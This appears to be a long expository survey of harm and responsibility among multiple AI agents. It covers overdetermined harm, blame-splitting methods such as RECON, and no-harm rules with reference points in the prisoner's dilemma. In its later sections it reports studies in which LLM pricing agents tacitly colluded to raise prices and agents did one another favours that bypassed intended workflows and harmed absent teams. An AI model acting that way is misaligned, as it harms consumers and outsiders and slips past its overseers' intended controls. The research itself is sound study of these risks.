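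Feit's version avoids this but has trouble with a case involving painkillers. Someone with a bad headache takes two pills. Either would have cured it alone, but together they also cause mild heartburn. Each pill is harmful, since the person would have been better off without it, so the two pills together count as harmful. But the person is also much better off than with no pills, so the pair counts as beneficial too. Carlson and colleagues think nothing can be both harmful and beneficial to the same person overall. They conclude that to harm someone is to affect their well-being negatively, and that no comparison with what would otherwise have happened can fully capture this. Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, instead keeps the original test and rejects plural harm, arguing that harming someone has to make a difference for the worse.

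To keep the corridor open, a developer needs to know only that any two robots block it, and can leave unsettled whether a third also contributes to the harm. The developer still has to decide what each robot should do, and Parfit's later view is more useful for that decision.

In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) withdrew the appeal to joint effects. He argued that groups make no decisions beyond those of their members, so each person should consider the likely effects of their own act. He compared people who overdetermine a harm to people in a flat valley, where higher ground represents better outcomes. No one can get higher by moving alone, but they could if they moved together. Trying makes nothing worse, and it helps if enough others try too.

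If avoiding the corridor lowers a robot's payoff, whether it should do so depends on what the others are likely to do. Suppose a detour lowers a robot's payoff by 1, and each of the other two robots independently uses the corridor with probability 0.9. The robot makes a difference only when exactly one of the others is there, which has a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Using the corridor therefore causes an expected harm of 0.18 × 6 = 1.08, so the detour is worthwhile. If the probability is 0.99 instead, the expected harm is only about 0.12, and the detour is not worthwhile. Each robot therefore has little reason to stay out of the corridor when the others are almost certain to use it.

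Parfit also considered killers who agree beforehand that both will shoot. By then neither shot made a difference, but the agreement did, because neither killer would have fired without it. Similarly, a developer who installs the same program in all three robots makes a single decision that leaves people 6 worse off, even though no individual robot's action makes them worse off. This argument doesn't apply when the robots belong to three companies that know nothing of one another's plans.

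### Rewards that count other agents

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give an agent a share of the rewards that others receive. When several agents act at once, the agent maximizes

α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + α₃r₃ + …,

where r₁ is its own reward, the other terms are its estimates of everyone else's, and each α is a "caring coefficient". An agent that cares about the others would, for example, return a tool to the shed when it has finished with it, so that they can use it.

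Another of their formulas is closer to the no-harm rule. It rewards the agent for how well others will be able to do after it has finished, capped at how well they could do at the start. The agent then gains nothing by making others better off than they were, but it loses reward if it leaves them worse off, which is still a penalty rather than a side-constraint.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that all the other agents follow fixed policies, which do not change in response to the learning agent. This makes the learning problem manageable, but the corridor problem returns. If each of the three robots treats the other two as fixed, it calculates that its own route does people no harm. Raising the caring coefficient makes no difference, because it multiplies a harm that the robot has calculated as zero.

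A newer system also has one acting agent (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*). It learns to smash a vat when somebody is trapped inside and to leave empty vats alone where it can. The trapped person in the simulation never moves, so joint harm can't occur.

### Dividing a joint penalty with RECON

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, listed side effects among several agents as an open question. They thought a solution would need "precise identification of the agent whose actions produce these undesirable effects". In the three-robot corridor, no single agent produces the harm. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method, RECON, instead divides the blame among the agents.

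Each robot first plans the best way to do its own task, ignoring side effects. A central monitor then calculates the penalty for all the plans together, and a second central program splits it into a separate penalty for each robot. Finally, the robots plan again, taking these penalties into account.

To split the penalty, RECON looks at a robot's counterfactual neighbours. These are situations identical to the present one except in features that the robot can change and that matter for the side effect, such as the size of its shelf. Let R be the current joint penalty, R* the largest joint penalty possible anywhere, and Rᵢ the lowest penalty among robot i's neighbours. RECON calculates

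bᵢ = ½(R* + ε + R − Rᵢ)

and charges robot i the share bᵢ / (sum of all the b's) of R. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero.

Suppose the largest possible penalty is 6. With three robots in the corridor, none could lower the penalty alone, so Rᵢ = 6 and each b is 3, ignoring ε. Each robot's share is 3/9 of 6, which is 2. With two robots, Rᵢ = 0 and each b is 6, so each robot's share is 3. These equal the Shapley shares, but RECON doesn't have to consider every combination of robots, which would be impractical with hundreds of them.

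The term R* keeps the charges from falling to zero, but it also makes the formula charge robots that do nothing wrong. Suppose two robots carry large shelves and a third passes through empty-handed. The third robot's b is 3 and the others' are 6, so the two with shelves are charged 2.4 each and the third is charged 1.2, although its Shapley share would be zero. If the worst possible penalty elsewhere in the warehouse were 60, the formula would barely distinguish them, charging about 2.06 to each robot with shelves and 1.88 to the one without.

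The penalties also cover only the original plans. If every robot switched to the same detour, they might block it instead. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore train a model to predict penalties for situations the original plans never reached, using the neighbours as extra examples.

They tested this version with two small wheeled robots making deliveries. The robots stood in for underwater vehicles whose chemical samples damage coral when several vehicles come close to it. The layout made some side effects unavoidable. The table shows how often the robots were in situations that counted as side effects, with standard deviations.

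| Method | Side-effect encounters |
|---|---|
| Naive policy, which ignores side effects | 40.33% ± 5.42 |
| Difference reward, based on each robot's own effect | 38.86% ± 6.73 |
| Considerate reward, adapted | 46.83% ± 4.77 |
| RECON with predicted penalties | 10.33% ± 5.33 |

Penalizing each robot for its own effect was hardly better than ignoring side effects. The considerate reward did worse than the naive policy. Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute this to each robot being less cautious when few robots share the penalty. In their adaptation, a robot considers the joint penalty minus its own share of the blame. The original method does not subtract this share, so this result is little evidence of how it would have done. The evidence for RECON is stronger, because it also reduced side effects most in three simulated settings, where only the half of the robots with the most blame had to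 change their plans.

RECON puts the task first, so a robot looks for the least harmful plan only among those that do its task as well as possible, or nearly as well if the developer allows some slack. Suppose the corridor takes ten minutes and the detour eleven. With no slack, all the robots keep using the corridor whatever their penalties. A side-constraint puts avoiding harm first, so it would keep the corridor open even if the detour took an hour. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that putting the task first is unsuitable where side effects threaten safety.

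The method also requires a monitor with access to all the robots' plans and, in advance, a rating of how bad each joint result would be, either from the developer or from human feedback. A company can run such a monitor in its own warehouse, but agents from rival companies that meet on a public network don't have one.

### Research on groups of agents since 2025

Rustagi and Saisubramanian presented RECON at a robotics conference in May 2025. Much of the later work traces or measures failures in groups of agents built on large language models. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou et al., 2025) traces the effect of one agent's action through the other agents' responses and uses the Shapley value to divide that effect among those agents.

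*AgentForesight* (2026) describes an auditor that watches a group of agents and raises an alarm at the first decisive error, reporting what went wrong, where, and which agent was responsible. Such an auditor could pick out the second robot if the three enter the corridor one by one, but no single step is decisive if they all enter at once.

*HARP* (2026) measures how far harm spreads by dividing the harm across the whole group by the harm from the agents or channels that an attacker has corrupted. This is useful when one bad message causes a chain of failures. But nobody has attacked the robots in the corridor, so the ratio's denominator would be zero.

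Language-model agents do cause harm through actions that are each allowed. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports experiments in which agents with separate goals and no incentive to cooperate often did one another favours that bypassed the intended workflow. Some of these favours caused avoidable harm to absent teams. Penalties for harm and feedback about consequences reduced the harmful favours without ending cooperation. Limiting agents to their own tasks worked better than only telling them to redirect requests. That limit would not help in the corridor, though, because carrying the shelves is each robot's own task.

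Another approach is to identify beforehand which groups can do harm. Li and Lorini (2026), in *Reasoning about Welfare-Affecting Capabilities in Concurrent Games*, call a group a danger to someone if it has a strategy that guarantees that person's worst outcome, whatever everyone else does. In their example, a robot needs to reach a charging station in either of two rooms, and two other robots each guard one door. Together the guards can keep it out forever, so the pair is a danger to it, but neither guard is a danger alone because the other may leave its door open.

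Under this definition, every pair of robots in the corridor is a danger to the people there, but no single robot is. This holds even though a third robot would have blocked the way anyway, because the definition depends on what a group can bring about, not on what would have happened without it. But under Li and Lorini's axioms, any larger group that contains a dangerous one can do whatever the smaller one can. A pair of shelf-carrying robots plus an idle cleaning robot is therefore a danger too, which is the same problem as in the blackbird example. As a sensible precaution, a developer could look for the smallest dangerous groups and give those a joint rule, although this wouldn't show who was at fault after an accident.

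If a group counted as one agent, we could apply the ordinary test by asking what would have happened without the whole group. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) offers a way to judge when several agents act as if they were a single agent with a coherent goal. Treating the group as one agent may fit agents that collude, but three robots on unrelated deliveries can block a corridor without sharing a goal.

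### When a harmful pattern becomes the baseline

The baseline for each robot's test includes whatever the other robots are now doing. If all three keep to their routes for months, the blocked corridor becomes part of each robot's normal surroundings. A fourth robot would also pass the test, even if the baseline were the state of the corridor when that robot started, because the corridor was already blocked by then.

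Some penalties would even encourage robots to keep causing harm together. If two robots are blocking the corridor and one of them leaves, the people gain 6 compared with what would have happened had it stayed. A penalty that counts gains as well as losses therefore gives the robot a reason not to leave.

A group of AI agents can settle into a pattern of behaviour that nobody chose. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interactions among language models can make a group favour one way of coordinating over others that are in principle just as good. If the favoured pattern harms outsiders, testing each agent separately while taking the pattern as given will not reveal the harm.

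Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is easier to detect, because each agent's defection lowers the other's payoff whatever the other does. But if the baseline is what both agents do now, each can keep defecting without leaving the other worse off than before.

The no-harm rule of Hargreaves Heap and Ismail instead assigns responsibility to the player who stays at an outcome. To protect the people in the corridor, we have to include them as a player, even if they have no choices to make. Suppose the reference point is an open corridor, where the people get 0, and play has moved to an outcome where three robots are in the corridor and the people get −6. No robot may stay there. The rule compares the people's payoffs at the two outcomes, regardless of whether the corridor would be blocked without that robot, so overdetermination excuses none of them. If all three pass instead of staying,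 the result is the open corridor.

In the model, passing restores the earlier outcome without any effort. In a warehouse, at least two robots would have to back out, and someone would have to decide which. The rule also puts all the blame on one robot, although it takes at least two to block the corridor. If one robot breaks the rule by staying, the blocked corridor becomes the new reference point, so a second robot can end the game there without breaking the rule.

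The rule's advantage also depends on where play starts. Suppose all three robots start in the corridor, and a detour would lower each robot's payoff by 1. Sending two of them around would lower the robots' combined payoff by 2 and raise the people's by 6. But the rule guarantees every player at least its starting payoff, so all three robots stay where they are unless the people can compensate them. This outcome is Pareto efficient, because clearing the corridor would make at least two robots worse off.

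## When efficiency survives a reference point set by a developer

The agents reach a Pareto efficient outcome no matter who picks the reference point, as long as three conditions hold. The reference point has to be an outcome of the game, all the agents have to use the same one, and each time a player stays, the outcome where they stayed has to become the new reference point. This follows from Hargreaves Heap and Ismail's theorem, which holds for every starting outcome. A developer, a court or a coin toss could make the choice, though it can greatly affect what each agent gets.

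The theorem's other assumptions still apply. The agents must look ahead, take turns, know one another's payoffs and never be indifferent between two outcomes. With three or more agents, resetting the count of repeated choices closes the gap in the written proof.

The cases below are new deductions from Hargreaves Heap and Ismail's definitions. They do not discuss developers or fixed benchmarks in their paper.

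### What the three conditions require

In the model, play starts at the reference point, but a developer might choose a reference point that differs from the agents' current outcome. Suppose two agents are at mutual defection (DD) in the prisoner's dilemma, and the developer names mutual cooperation (CC) as the reference point. If both pass, the result is CC, so each agent can secure 3, and no other outcome gives both of them that much. The result is efficient, but something has to switch both agents to cooperation when they pass.

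None of the three baselines used for single agents meets all the conditions. The starting state can be an outcome that every agent shares, but it never moves. The result of inaction may not be an outcome of the agents' game. The stepwise inaction baseline moves after every action, including harmful ones, so if one agent cuts another's payoff from 3 to 1, the next comparison starts from 1. In the theorem, a stay can never lower the standard that protects the other agents.

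### A benchmark that is too low

Suppose a developer's benchmark is a situation in which both agents are switched off and get 0 each. The lowest payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is 1, so no outcome leaves either agent below the benchmark, and the rule forbids nothing. If the agents choose once, at the same time, both defect (DD), as they would without the rule.

In the theorem, the reference point is both the standard for judging harm and the result if everyone passes. A fixed benchmark replaces it only as the standard for harm, so when players take turns, we need a separate rule for what happens if everyone passes. We assume the result is then the last outcome where a player stayed, or the starting outcome if nobody has stayed.

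Taking turns doesn't always lead to an efficient outcome when the benchmark is low. In the earlier game with outcomes (4, 3), (1, 4), (2, 1) and (3, 2), farsighted players with no ban on harm go from (1, 4) to (3, 2) and stop there, although both would prefer (4, 3). A fixed benchmark of (0, 0) forbids nothing in this game, so the players still stop at (3, 2).

With the benchmark fixed at (0, 0), the proof fails at the step that protects a player who has stayed. In the theorem, once Row has stayed at (3, 2), Column may no longer stay at (1, 4), so Row can safely help to bring about (4, 3). Under the fixed benchmark, Column may still stay at (1, 4), because Row's payoff there is 1, which is above 0.

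The other half of the proof still holds with a fixed benchmark if that benchmark is the outcome where play starts. Each player can still secure its starting payoff by passing, so play that starts at an efficient outcome ends there. The missing step matters only when play starts at an inefficient outcome and could get stuck at a better one that is still inefficient.

Letting the benchmark move is enough to fix the problem with a low one. Suppose play in the prisoner's dilemma starts at DD with a benchmark of (0, 0), but the first time an agent stays put, the current outcome becomes the new benchmark. Row can then stay at DD, making it the benchmark, and the agents reach CC in the usual way. The developer's original benchmark matters very little, since either agent can replace it on its first turn.

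### When a fixed benchmark works

The outcome may still be efficient even when the proof no longer applies. Suppose the two agents in the prisoner's dilemma choose at the same time, and neither may leave the other below a fixed benchmark. The outcome then depends on how high the benchmark is.

| Fixed benchmark for each agent | What the rule allows | Result of one simultaneous choice |
|---|---|---|
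| 1 or less | Anything | DD |
| Above 1, up to 2 | Defecting only if the other defects | CC or DD |
| Above 2, up to 3 | Only cooperating | CC |
| Above 3 | No outcome in which both follow the rule | None |

If the agents don't take turns, a benchmark between 2 and 3 does better than a reference point of DD, which leaves mutual defection as a possible equilibrium. With a benchmark of 2.5, an agent has to cooperate even if the other defects, because defecting would leave the other with only 2. If the agents take turns starting from DD, any fixed benchmark above 1 and up to 3 leads to CC.

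However, the developer has to know the payoffs to set such a benchmark. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with setting the weight of an impact penalty. The range of useful weights can be very small, and developers often start with a high weight and lower it in steps until the agent behaves as they want. If a step is too large, the agent can go straight from doing nothing to doing damage. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer who lowered the benchmark from 3.5 to 1 in one step would miss every value that works.

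In many small games, a benchmark that forbids nothing doesn't reduce efficiency, because farsighted players do well without a ban. Among the games of conflict, only the prisoner's dilemma was a problem. Brams and Ismail also count 21 two-by-two games in which one outcome is best for both players, and that outcome is always an equilibrium for farsighted players.

They give a larger game in which foresight leads to an efficient but lopsided result.

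| | Column plays left | Column plays middle | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 6, 1 | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| **Row plays bottom** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 2, 5 |

Under Brams and Ismail's rules, play ends at (2, 5) wherever it starts. This outcome is efficient because Column can get more only at (1, 6), where Row gets less. If (4, 4) were the reference point, the no-harm rule would keep play at (4, 4). A low fixed benchmark would remove Row's protection in this game, but the outcome would still be efficient.

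These counts cover very small games and come from papers that use slightly different rules for taking turns. The game that ends at (3, 2) shows how much the exact procedure can matter. A developer who relies on a low benchmark therefore has to check the particular game. This check is unnecessary if the developer lets the reference point move, because the theorem then applies.

### A benchmark that nobody can reach

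Now suppose the developer sets the benchmark at 3.5 for each agent, which might be what each achieved on an older, faster server. No outcome of this game gives both agents that much.

Row may stay only where Column gets at least 3.5, which is only at CD. Column may stay only at DC. Since they can't both stay at the same outcome, the game can end only when both players pass. If play starts at DD, it ends at DD. Row could change that by staying at CD, but Column would then pass and keep its 4, leaving Row with 1.

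The rule forbids CC because each agent would get 3 instead of 3.5, yet the agents end up with 2 each. This happens because the rule restricts staying, while the result of passing can be as far below the benchmark as the starting point was. A developer who raises the benchmark to protect the agents better can therefore leave them worse off.

Replacing the benchmark with the outcome at which an agent first stays doesn't help in this case, because the rule forbids either agent to stay at DD. Neither can therefore make DD the reference point, as Row did when the benchmark was (0, 0). A better repair is to compare each agent's payoff with the lower of the benchmark and its payoff at the current reference point. At DD the lower number is 2, so both may stay at CC. Once one of them has stayed there, the lower number is 3, and the rule works as it does in the theorem.

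Developers could easily make this mistake with a baseline that describes good behaviour. Where doing nothing is unsafe, Lindner and colleagues suggest deriving the baseline from a policy that experts know to be safe, though designing one takes time and isn't always feasible. For a single car, such a policy might be careful driving. For a group, experts might describe how well each agent could do if the others gave way to it, but the agents can't all do that well at once.

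### A different benchmark for each agent

In the next case, each developer uses a real outcome of the game as the reference point, but they choose different ones. Row's developer chooses DC, with payoffs (4, 1), and Column's chooses CD, with payoffs (1, 4). Neither agent may then leave the other with less than 1. No outcome gives either agent less than 1, so the two rules forbid nothing. If the agents choose once, simultaneously, both defect (DD).

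Neither benchmark would have caused inefficiency if both agents had used it and let it move. Play starting from (4, 1), for example, would have stayed at that unequal but efficient outcome. The inefficiency comes from combining the two benchmarks. Each company could truthfully advertise that its agent never harms anyone relative to a possible outcome, and an inspector who looked at only one agent would find no violation.

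Developers can also cause a problem by being generous to the other agent. Suppose that Row's developer takes CD as the standard, so Row may not leave Column with less than 4, and Column's developer takes DC, so Column may not leave Row with less than 4. Row may then stay only at CD, and Column only at DC. If they start at DD and take turns, they can never agree on CC, just as with the benchmark of 3.5.

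The selfish benchmarks are easier to repair because the agents don't have to agree on a starting point in advance. If both accept that an outcome becomes their new shared reference point whenever one of them stays there, Row can stay at DD, and from there they reach CC. But both have to accept this procedure, and each has to know that the other will follow it, which agents from rival companies may have no way to check.

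### People outside the game

The theorem covers only the players. Suppose two shops use AI agents to set their prices, with the same payoffs as in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting means charging a low price, and cooperating means charging a high one. A consumer gets 6 when both prices are low (DD) and 1 when both are high (CC). If the no-harm rule counts only harm to the agents, it takes them from DD to CC. Each agent gains 1 and the consumer loses 5.

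If the consumer also counts as a player, despite setting no price, neither agent may stay at CC, because the consumer would get 1 instead of 6. They can't move to CD or DC either, because one agent would get 1 instead of 2. Mutual defection, which was inefficient for the two agents alone, is efficient for all three players, and play that starts there stays there.

The outcome with high prices, CC, is also efficient for all three, because at every other outcome at least one agent gets less than 3. In general, if an outcome is efficient among the agents and they are never indifferent, any other outcome makes at least one agent worse off, so it stays efficient when more people are added. However, a consumer who is left out loses protection from harm.

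The outcome can still be inefficient in two cases. If the agents are indifferent between two outcomes, they may settle on the one that is worse for consumers. Leaving people out can also cause inefficiency when those people could pay the agents to behave differently. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) had four language models set prices in a simulated market where each seller earns about 0.08 at the competitive price and 0.20 at the monopoly price. Under Lee's demand formula, moving to the monopoly price reduces consumer surplus by about 0.66 and raises the four sellers' combined profit by about 0.48. Consumers could pay the sellers slightly more than 0.48 to keep prices low, and everyone would be better off than at the monopoly price. The agents cannot reach this bargain because their table of prices doesn't include it.

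### Evidence from AI pricing agents

AI agents can reach high prices without a no-harm rule or an instruction to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices over 300 periods. The agents could communicate only through their prices and were instructed to maximize long-run profit. Prices rose above the competitive level, at consumers' expense, with both sets of instructions tested. With one set, total profits came close to those of a monopoly. A later version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

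Fish and colleagues found that these agents refrained from cutting prices partly to avoid a price war. The agents were not acting out of concern for each other. When the researchers rewound a simulation and added a sentence about avoiding price wars to an agent's notes, that agent's price rose by about 5 percent of the difference between the monopoly price and cost.

How much agents collude depends on the model. Lee used the cheapest models from four providers. In markets where all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents captured 79 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would make over competitive prices, Gemini agents 72 percent and DeepSeek agents 24 percent. GPT agents captured none of it because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level, which also hurt consumers. Mixing models did not reduce collusion on average.

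*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most such studies put nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets, and that field data are scarce because companies have only recently begun to use language models for pricing. Some field evidence exists for older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted it, but not when only one did.

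A no-harm rule among the sellers could make high prices harder to undo. In Lee's market, a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three charge the monopoly price raises its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and cuts each rival's to 0.08. If the reference point is the monopoly price, the rule forbids the seller from keeping the lower price, even though such price cuts are how competition normally helps consumers. Counting consumers as players would not lift the ban, because the rivals would still lose. The rule protects consumers from a price rise only if play starts before the rise.

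Experiments with penalties suggest that it helps to make agents bear the cost of consumers' losses. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment of Fish and colleagues with the model DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With the instructions that encouraged higher prices, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 percent above the monopoly price. Garra then compared three remedies:

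- A warning in the instructions lowered prices, but many stayed above the competitive level.
- Subtracting expected legal damages from an agent's profit brought prices close to the competitive level.
- Adding another seller that set its prices at random lowered them the most.

The damages grew with the overcharge, so they worked like an impact penalty that counts consumers' losses, unlike a fixed fine. In the economic model Garra drew on, fixed fines alone do not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, while damages lower it. The experiment used one inexpensive model, and Garra calls the evidence preliminary. None of the three remedies was a side-constraint, so the experiment did not test a no-harm rule that includes consumers.

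### A measure that misses what matters

A developer usually can't observe payoffs directly and has to use a proxy, such as the time each agent gets on the server. The theorem assumes that harm is measured by the same payoffs that guide the agents' choices. When it isn't, the outcome can be inefficient even if the reference point meets all three conditions.

Suppose the server has ten free hours a day. The table shows how many hours each agent gets, with Row's first.

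| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 4 | 2, 8 |
| **Row defects** | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

When both agents defect, they get more hours than when both cooperate, but the overloaded server runs so slowly that each gets less done. Their payoffs are still those of the prisoner's dilemma, 2 each when both defect (DD) and 3 each when both cooperate (CC).

Now suppose play starts at DD and the rule compares hours. Both agents would be better off at CC, but neither may stay there, because the proxy counts the other's drop from five hours to four as harm. Row may stay at CD, where Column has eight hours, but that would make CD the reference point and leave Row with a payoff of 1. Column has the same problem at DC, so the agents remain at DD.

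A proxy can also hide real harm. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The system may choose a reaction that produces little waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces more waste, all of it harmless. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't solve this, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a lower one still favours the toxic reaction. Under a no-harm rule that measured harm by the mass of waste, switching from the harmless reaction to the toxic one would not count as harming the neighbours.

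Learning people's preferences from their feedback might give a better measure, but it introduces its own errors. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) compares an AI policy trained on human feedback with the policy that maximizes average welfare. Each policy has several effects, and each person's welfare is a weighted sum of them. For example, the best policy might have effects of 3 and 1, and the trained one effects of 2 and 2.

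| Person's weights on the two effects | Welfare under the best policy | Welfare under the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Average | 5.75 | 5.5 |

The trained policy lowers average welfare and harms the first person, but it isn't Pareto inefficient compared with the best policy, because the second person gains. If a developer took the trained policy as the reference point, the unit of welfare the first person lost would not count as harm, because the comparison would start after the loss.

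The difficulty is greater still if the payoffs are meant to represent the AI agents' own welfare. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used stand-ins for welfare such as kind treatment, finishing a task and being able to leave a distressing situation. These come from human ideas of welfare, and the researchers accept that some may not be good for the models. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by having the payoffs measure only how well each agent does its task, but the rule then protects only task performance, not welfare.

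### Reference points that determine pay

In a related model, the choice of reference point does affect efficiency. In *A Free and Fair Economy*, Demeze-Jouatsa, Pongou and Tondji (2021) study people who choose their actions at the same time and then share what they produce. The reference point, which can be everyone doing nothing, determines each person's pay because they divide the output with the Shapley value, based on what each person adds by switching from the reference action to their chosen one.

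They prove that such an economy always has an equilibrium in which nobody needs to randomize. But the equilibrium can be inefficient, as in one of their examples with two people, Row and Column. The table shows Row and Column's total output, and the reference point is the combination of *a1* and *b1*.

| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| **a2** | 13 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
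| **a3** | 3 | 13 | 7 | 1 |

If Row plays *a3* and Column plays *b2*, they produce 13 together. Row adds 3 by switching first and 13 by switching second, so Row gets the average, 8, and Column gets the other 5. But this is not an equilibrium, because Column could get 8 by switching to *b3*. The only equilibrium is *a2* with *b3*, where they produce 2 and Row gets 1.5 and Column 0.5, much less than each would get with *a3* and *b2*.

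Demeze-Jouatsa and colleagues show that a different reference point can solve this. The designer picks the outcome with the highest output, and everyone who keeps to it gets an equal share. If one person departs, that person bears the whole change in output. With *a3* and *b2* as the reference point, each person starts with 6.5. If Column switches to *b3*, output falls from 13 to 7, and Column's pay falls by 6 to 0.5. Neither person gains by departing, and this example has no other equilibrium.

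In the free and fair economy, the reference point leads to efficiency for a different reason than in the no-harm theorem. Changing it changes what people earn, so an efficient choice becomes worthwhile for each of them. In the no-harm game, the reference point affects only where a player may stay, not the payoffs. Any starting outcome in that game leads to efficiency because the reference point moves during play. In the free and fair economy it stays fixed, so the designer has to choose it well.

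To choose the reference point well, the developer has to know which outcome produces the most. A developer who knows this could often just tell the agents to bring that outcome about, though with the new reference point they would have no reason to disobey. Demeze-Jouatsa and colleagues also prove that, whatever the reference point, at least one equilibrium is efficient if people share a large enough part of the output equally. Equal sharing doesn't require the developer to find the best outcome first, but it weakens the link between what people contribute and what they earn.

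### The cases compared

The table sets out the cases for the no-harm rule. All the examples use the prisoner's dilemma except where it gives another game.

| Reference point or benchmark | What goes wrong | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any outcome, shared by all and replaced by each stay | Nothing, if the theorem's other assumptions hold | Efficient | None needed |
| Fixed at (0, 0) | The rule forbids nothing, and staying protects nobody | DD in one simultaneous choice; (3, 2) with turns in the game that contains (4, 3) | Let each stay replace the benchmark |
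| Fixed at (3.5, 3.5), starting at DD | The agents can never both stay at one outcome | DD | Use the benchmark or the current payoff, whichever is lower |
| (4, 1) for Row's rule and (1, 4) for Column's | The agents use different standards, which together forbid nothing | DD in one simultaneous choice | Share one reference point |
| DD, with the consumer left out | The rule does not protect the consumer | CC, which is efficient, but the consumer falls from 6 to 1 | Count the consumer as a player before prices rise |
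| DD, with harm measured in server hours | An improvement for both agents counts as harm | DD | Measure harm by the agents' payoffs |

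## Who gains from the choice of the status quo

Suppose play in the prisoner's dilemma between the two agents on one server starts at CD, where Row gets 1 and Column gets 4. This outcome is efficient, so play stays there. Row would normally defend itself by defecting too, which would raise its payoff to 2. But settling at DD would lower Column's payoff by 2, so the no-harm rule forbids it. Row is therefore worse off than if neither agent followed the rule, and Column keeps its gain from defecting while Row cooperates.

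The rule can also shift payoffs from one player to the other without changing the total. In the earlier game with outcomes (4, 3), (1, 4), (2, 1) and (3, 2), play that starts at (1, 4) stays there under the rule but ends at (3, 2) without it. Row therefore gets 1 instead of 3 under the rule, and Column gets 4 instead of 2. The outcome (4, 3) has the highest total, but the rule blocks it because Column would lose 1, even though Row would gain 3.

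### Paying the player who would lose

Row gains enough from (4, 3) to cover Column's loss. If Row pays Column more than 1 and less than 3, both are better off than at (1, 4). The agents can reach this deal only if the game includes the payment as an action. Suppose Row can play top and also pay Column 1.5.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
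| **Row plays top and pays 1.5** | 2.5, 4.5 | −0.5, 5.5 |
| **Row plays bottom** | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |

The starting point (1, 4) is no longer efficient, because (2.5, 4.5) is better for both. By the theorem, play must end at an efficient outcome that gives Row at least 1 and Column at least 4, and only (2.5, 4.5) qualifies. Row can safely pay first, because Column may not keep the money and stay on the right, which would leave Row with −0.5. Once Column has moved left, Row may not end play having stopped paying, because Column would then get only 3.

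Compensation raises the total, but the starting point still affects who gets what. If play starts at CD in the prisoner's dilemma, Row would have to pay Column at least 1 to stop defecting and move to CC. Row would then end up with at most 2, compared with 3 if play had started at CC.

### Fallback points in bargaining

Economists have studied the same effect in bargaining, where the fallback is what each side gets if they fail to agree. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed maximizing the product of the two sides' gains over the fallback. Suppose two people are dividing 10 units and get nothing if they disagree. If the first person's share is x, the product is x(10 − x), which is highest when each gets 5. If the first person would get 4 without a deal and the second still gets nothing, the product is (x − 4)(10 − x), which is highest when the first gets 7 and the second gets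 3, so that each gains 3 over the fallback.

In this example, a person whose fallback rises by 1 gets another half unit in the final split. William Thomson's *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987) shows that, under the best-known bargaining solutions, a side gets more if its fallback rises and the others' stay the same.

If players in the game above can make payments of any size, Nash's solution divides the highest total payoff, 7, between them. Starting from (1, 4), they split a gain of 2 equally and reach (2, 5). Starting from (3, 2), they also gain 1 each and reach (4, 3). Row therefore ends with 2 less when play starts at (1, 4), which equals the difference between its two starting payoffs.

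The fallback also gives people a reason to make threats, which *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) added to the theory. Suppose two people dividing 10 units have fallbacks of 4 and 3. They split the remaining 3 equally and get 5.5 and 4.5. Now suppose the first person threatens to do something, if talks fail, that would leave them 1 unit worse off and the other person 3 units worse off. The fallbacks become 3 and 0, and the split becomes 6.5 and 3.5. The first person gains 1 unit by making both fallbacks worse, and doesn't have to carry out the threat if the other person gives in.

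A bad fallback is even more useful to someone who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. *Political resource allocation, controlled agendas, and the status quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who wants the largest possible budget and proposes one to voters, who keep the status quo if they reject it. Suppose a voter's ideal budget is 5 and the voter prefers whichever option is closer to it. If the status quo is 4, the voter accepts any increase up to 6, but if it is 1, the voter accepts any increase up to 9, because 9 and 1 are equally far from 5.

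The official therefore gets 3 more when the status quo is further below what the voter wants. A budget of 9 passes a no-harm test because it leaves the voter no worse off than the status quo of 1, but the official gets the whole gain. That budget is also efficient for these two people, since any cut would help the voter and hurt the official.

### Why developers would distort the reference point

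If Row's developer could choose any outcome of the prisoner's dilemma as the reference point, it would choose DC, where Row gets 4. An outside operator might try to prevent this by using whatever the agents are doing at noon as the reference point. But if the developers know this, they can change what their agents do before noon. The table shows the agents' eventual payoffs for each outcome they could be playing at noon.

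| | Column cooperates at noon | Column defects at noon |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates at noon** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row defects at noon** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

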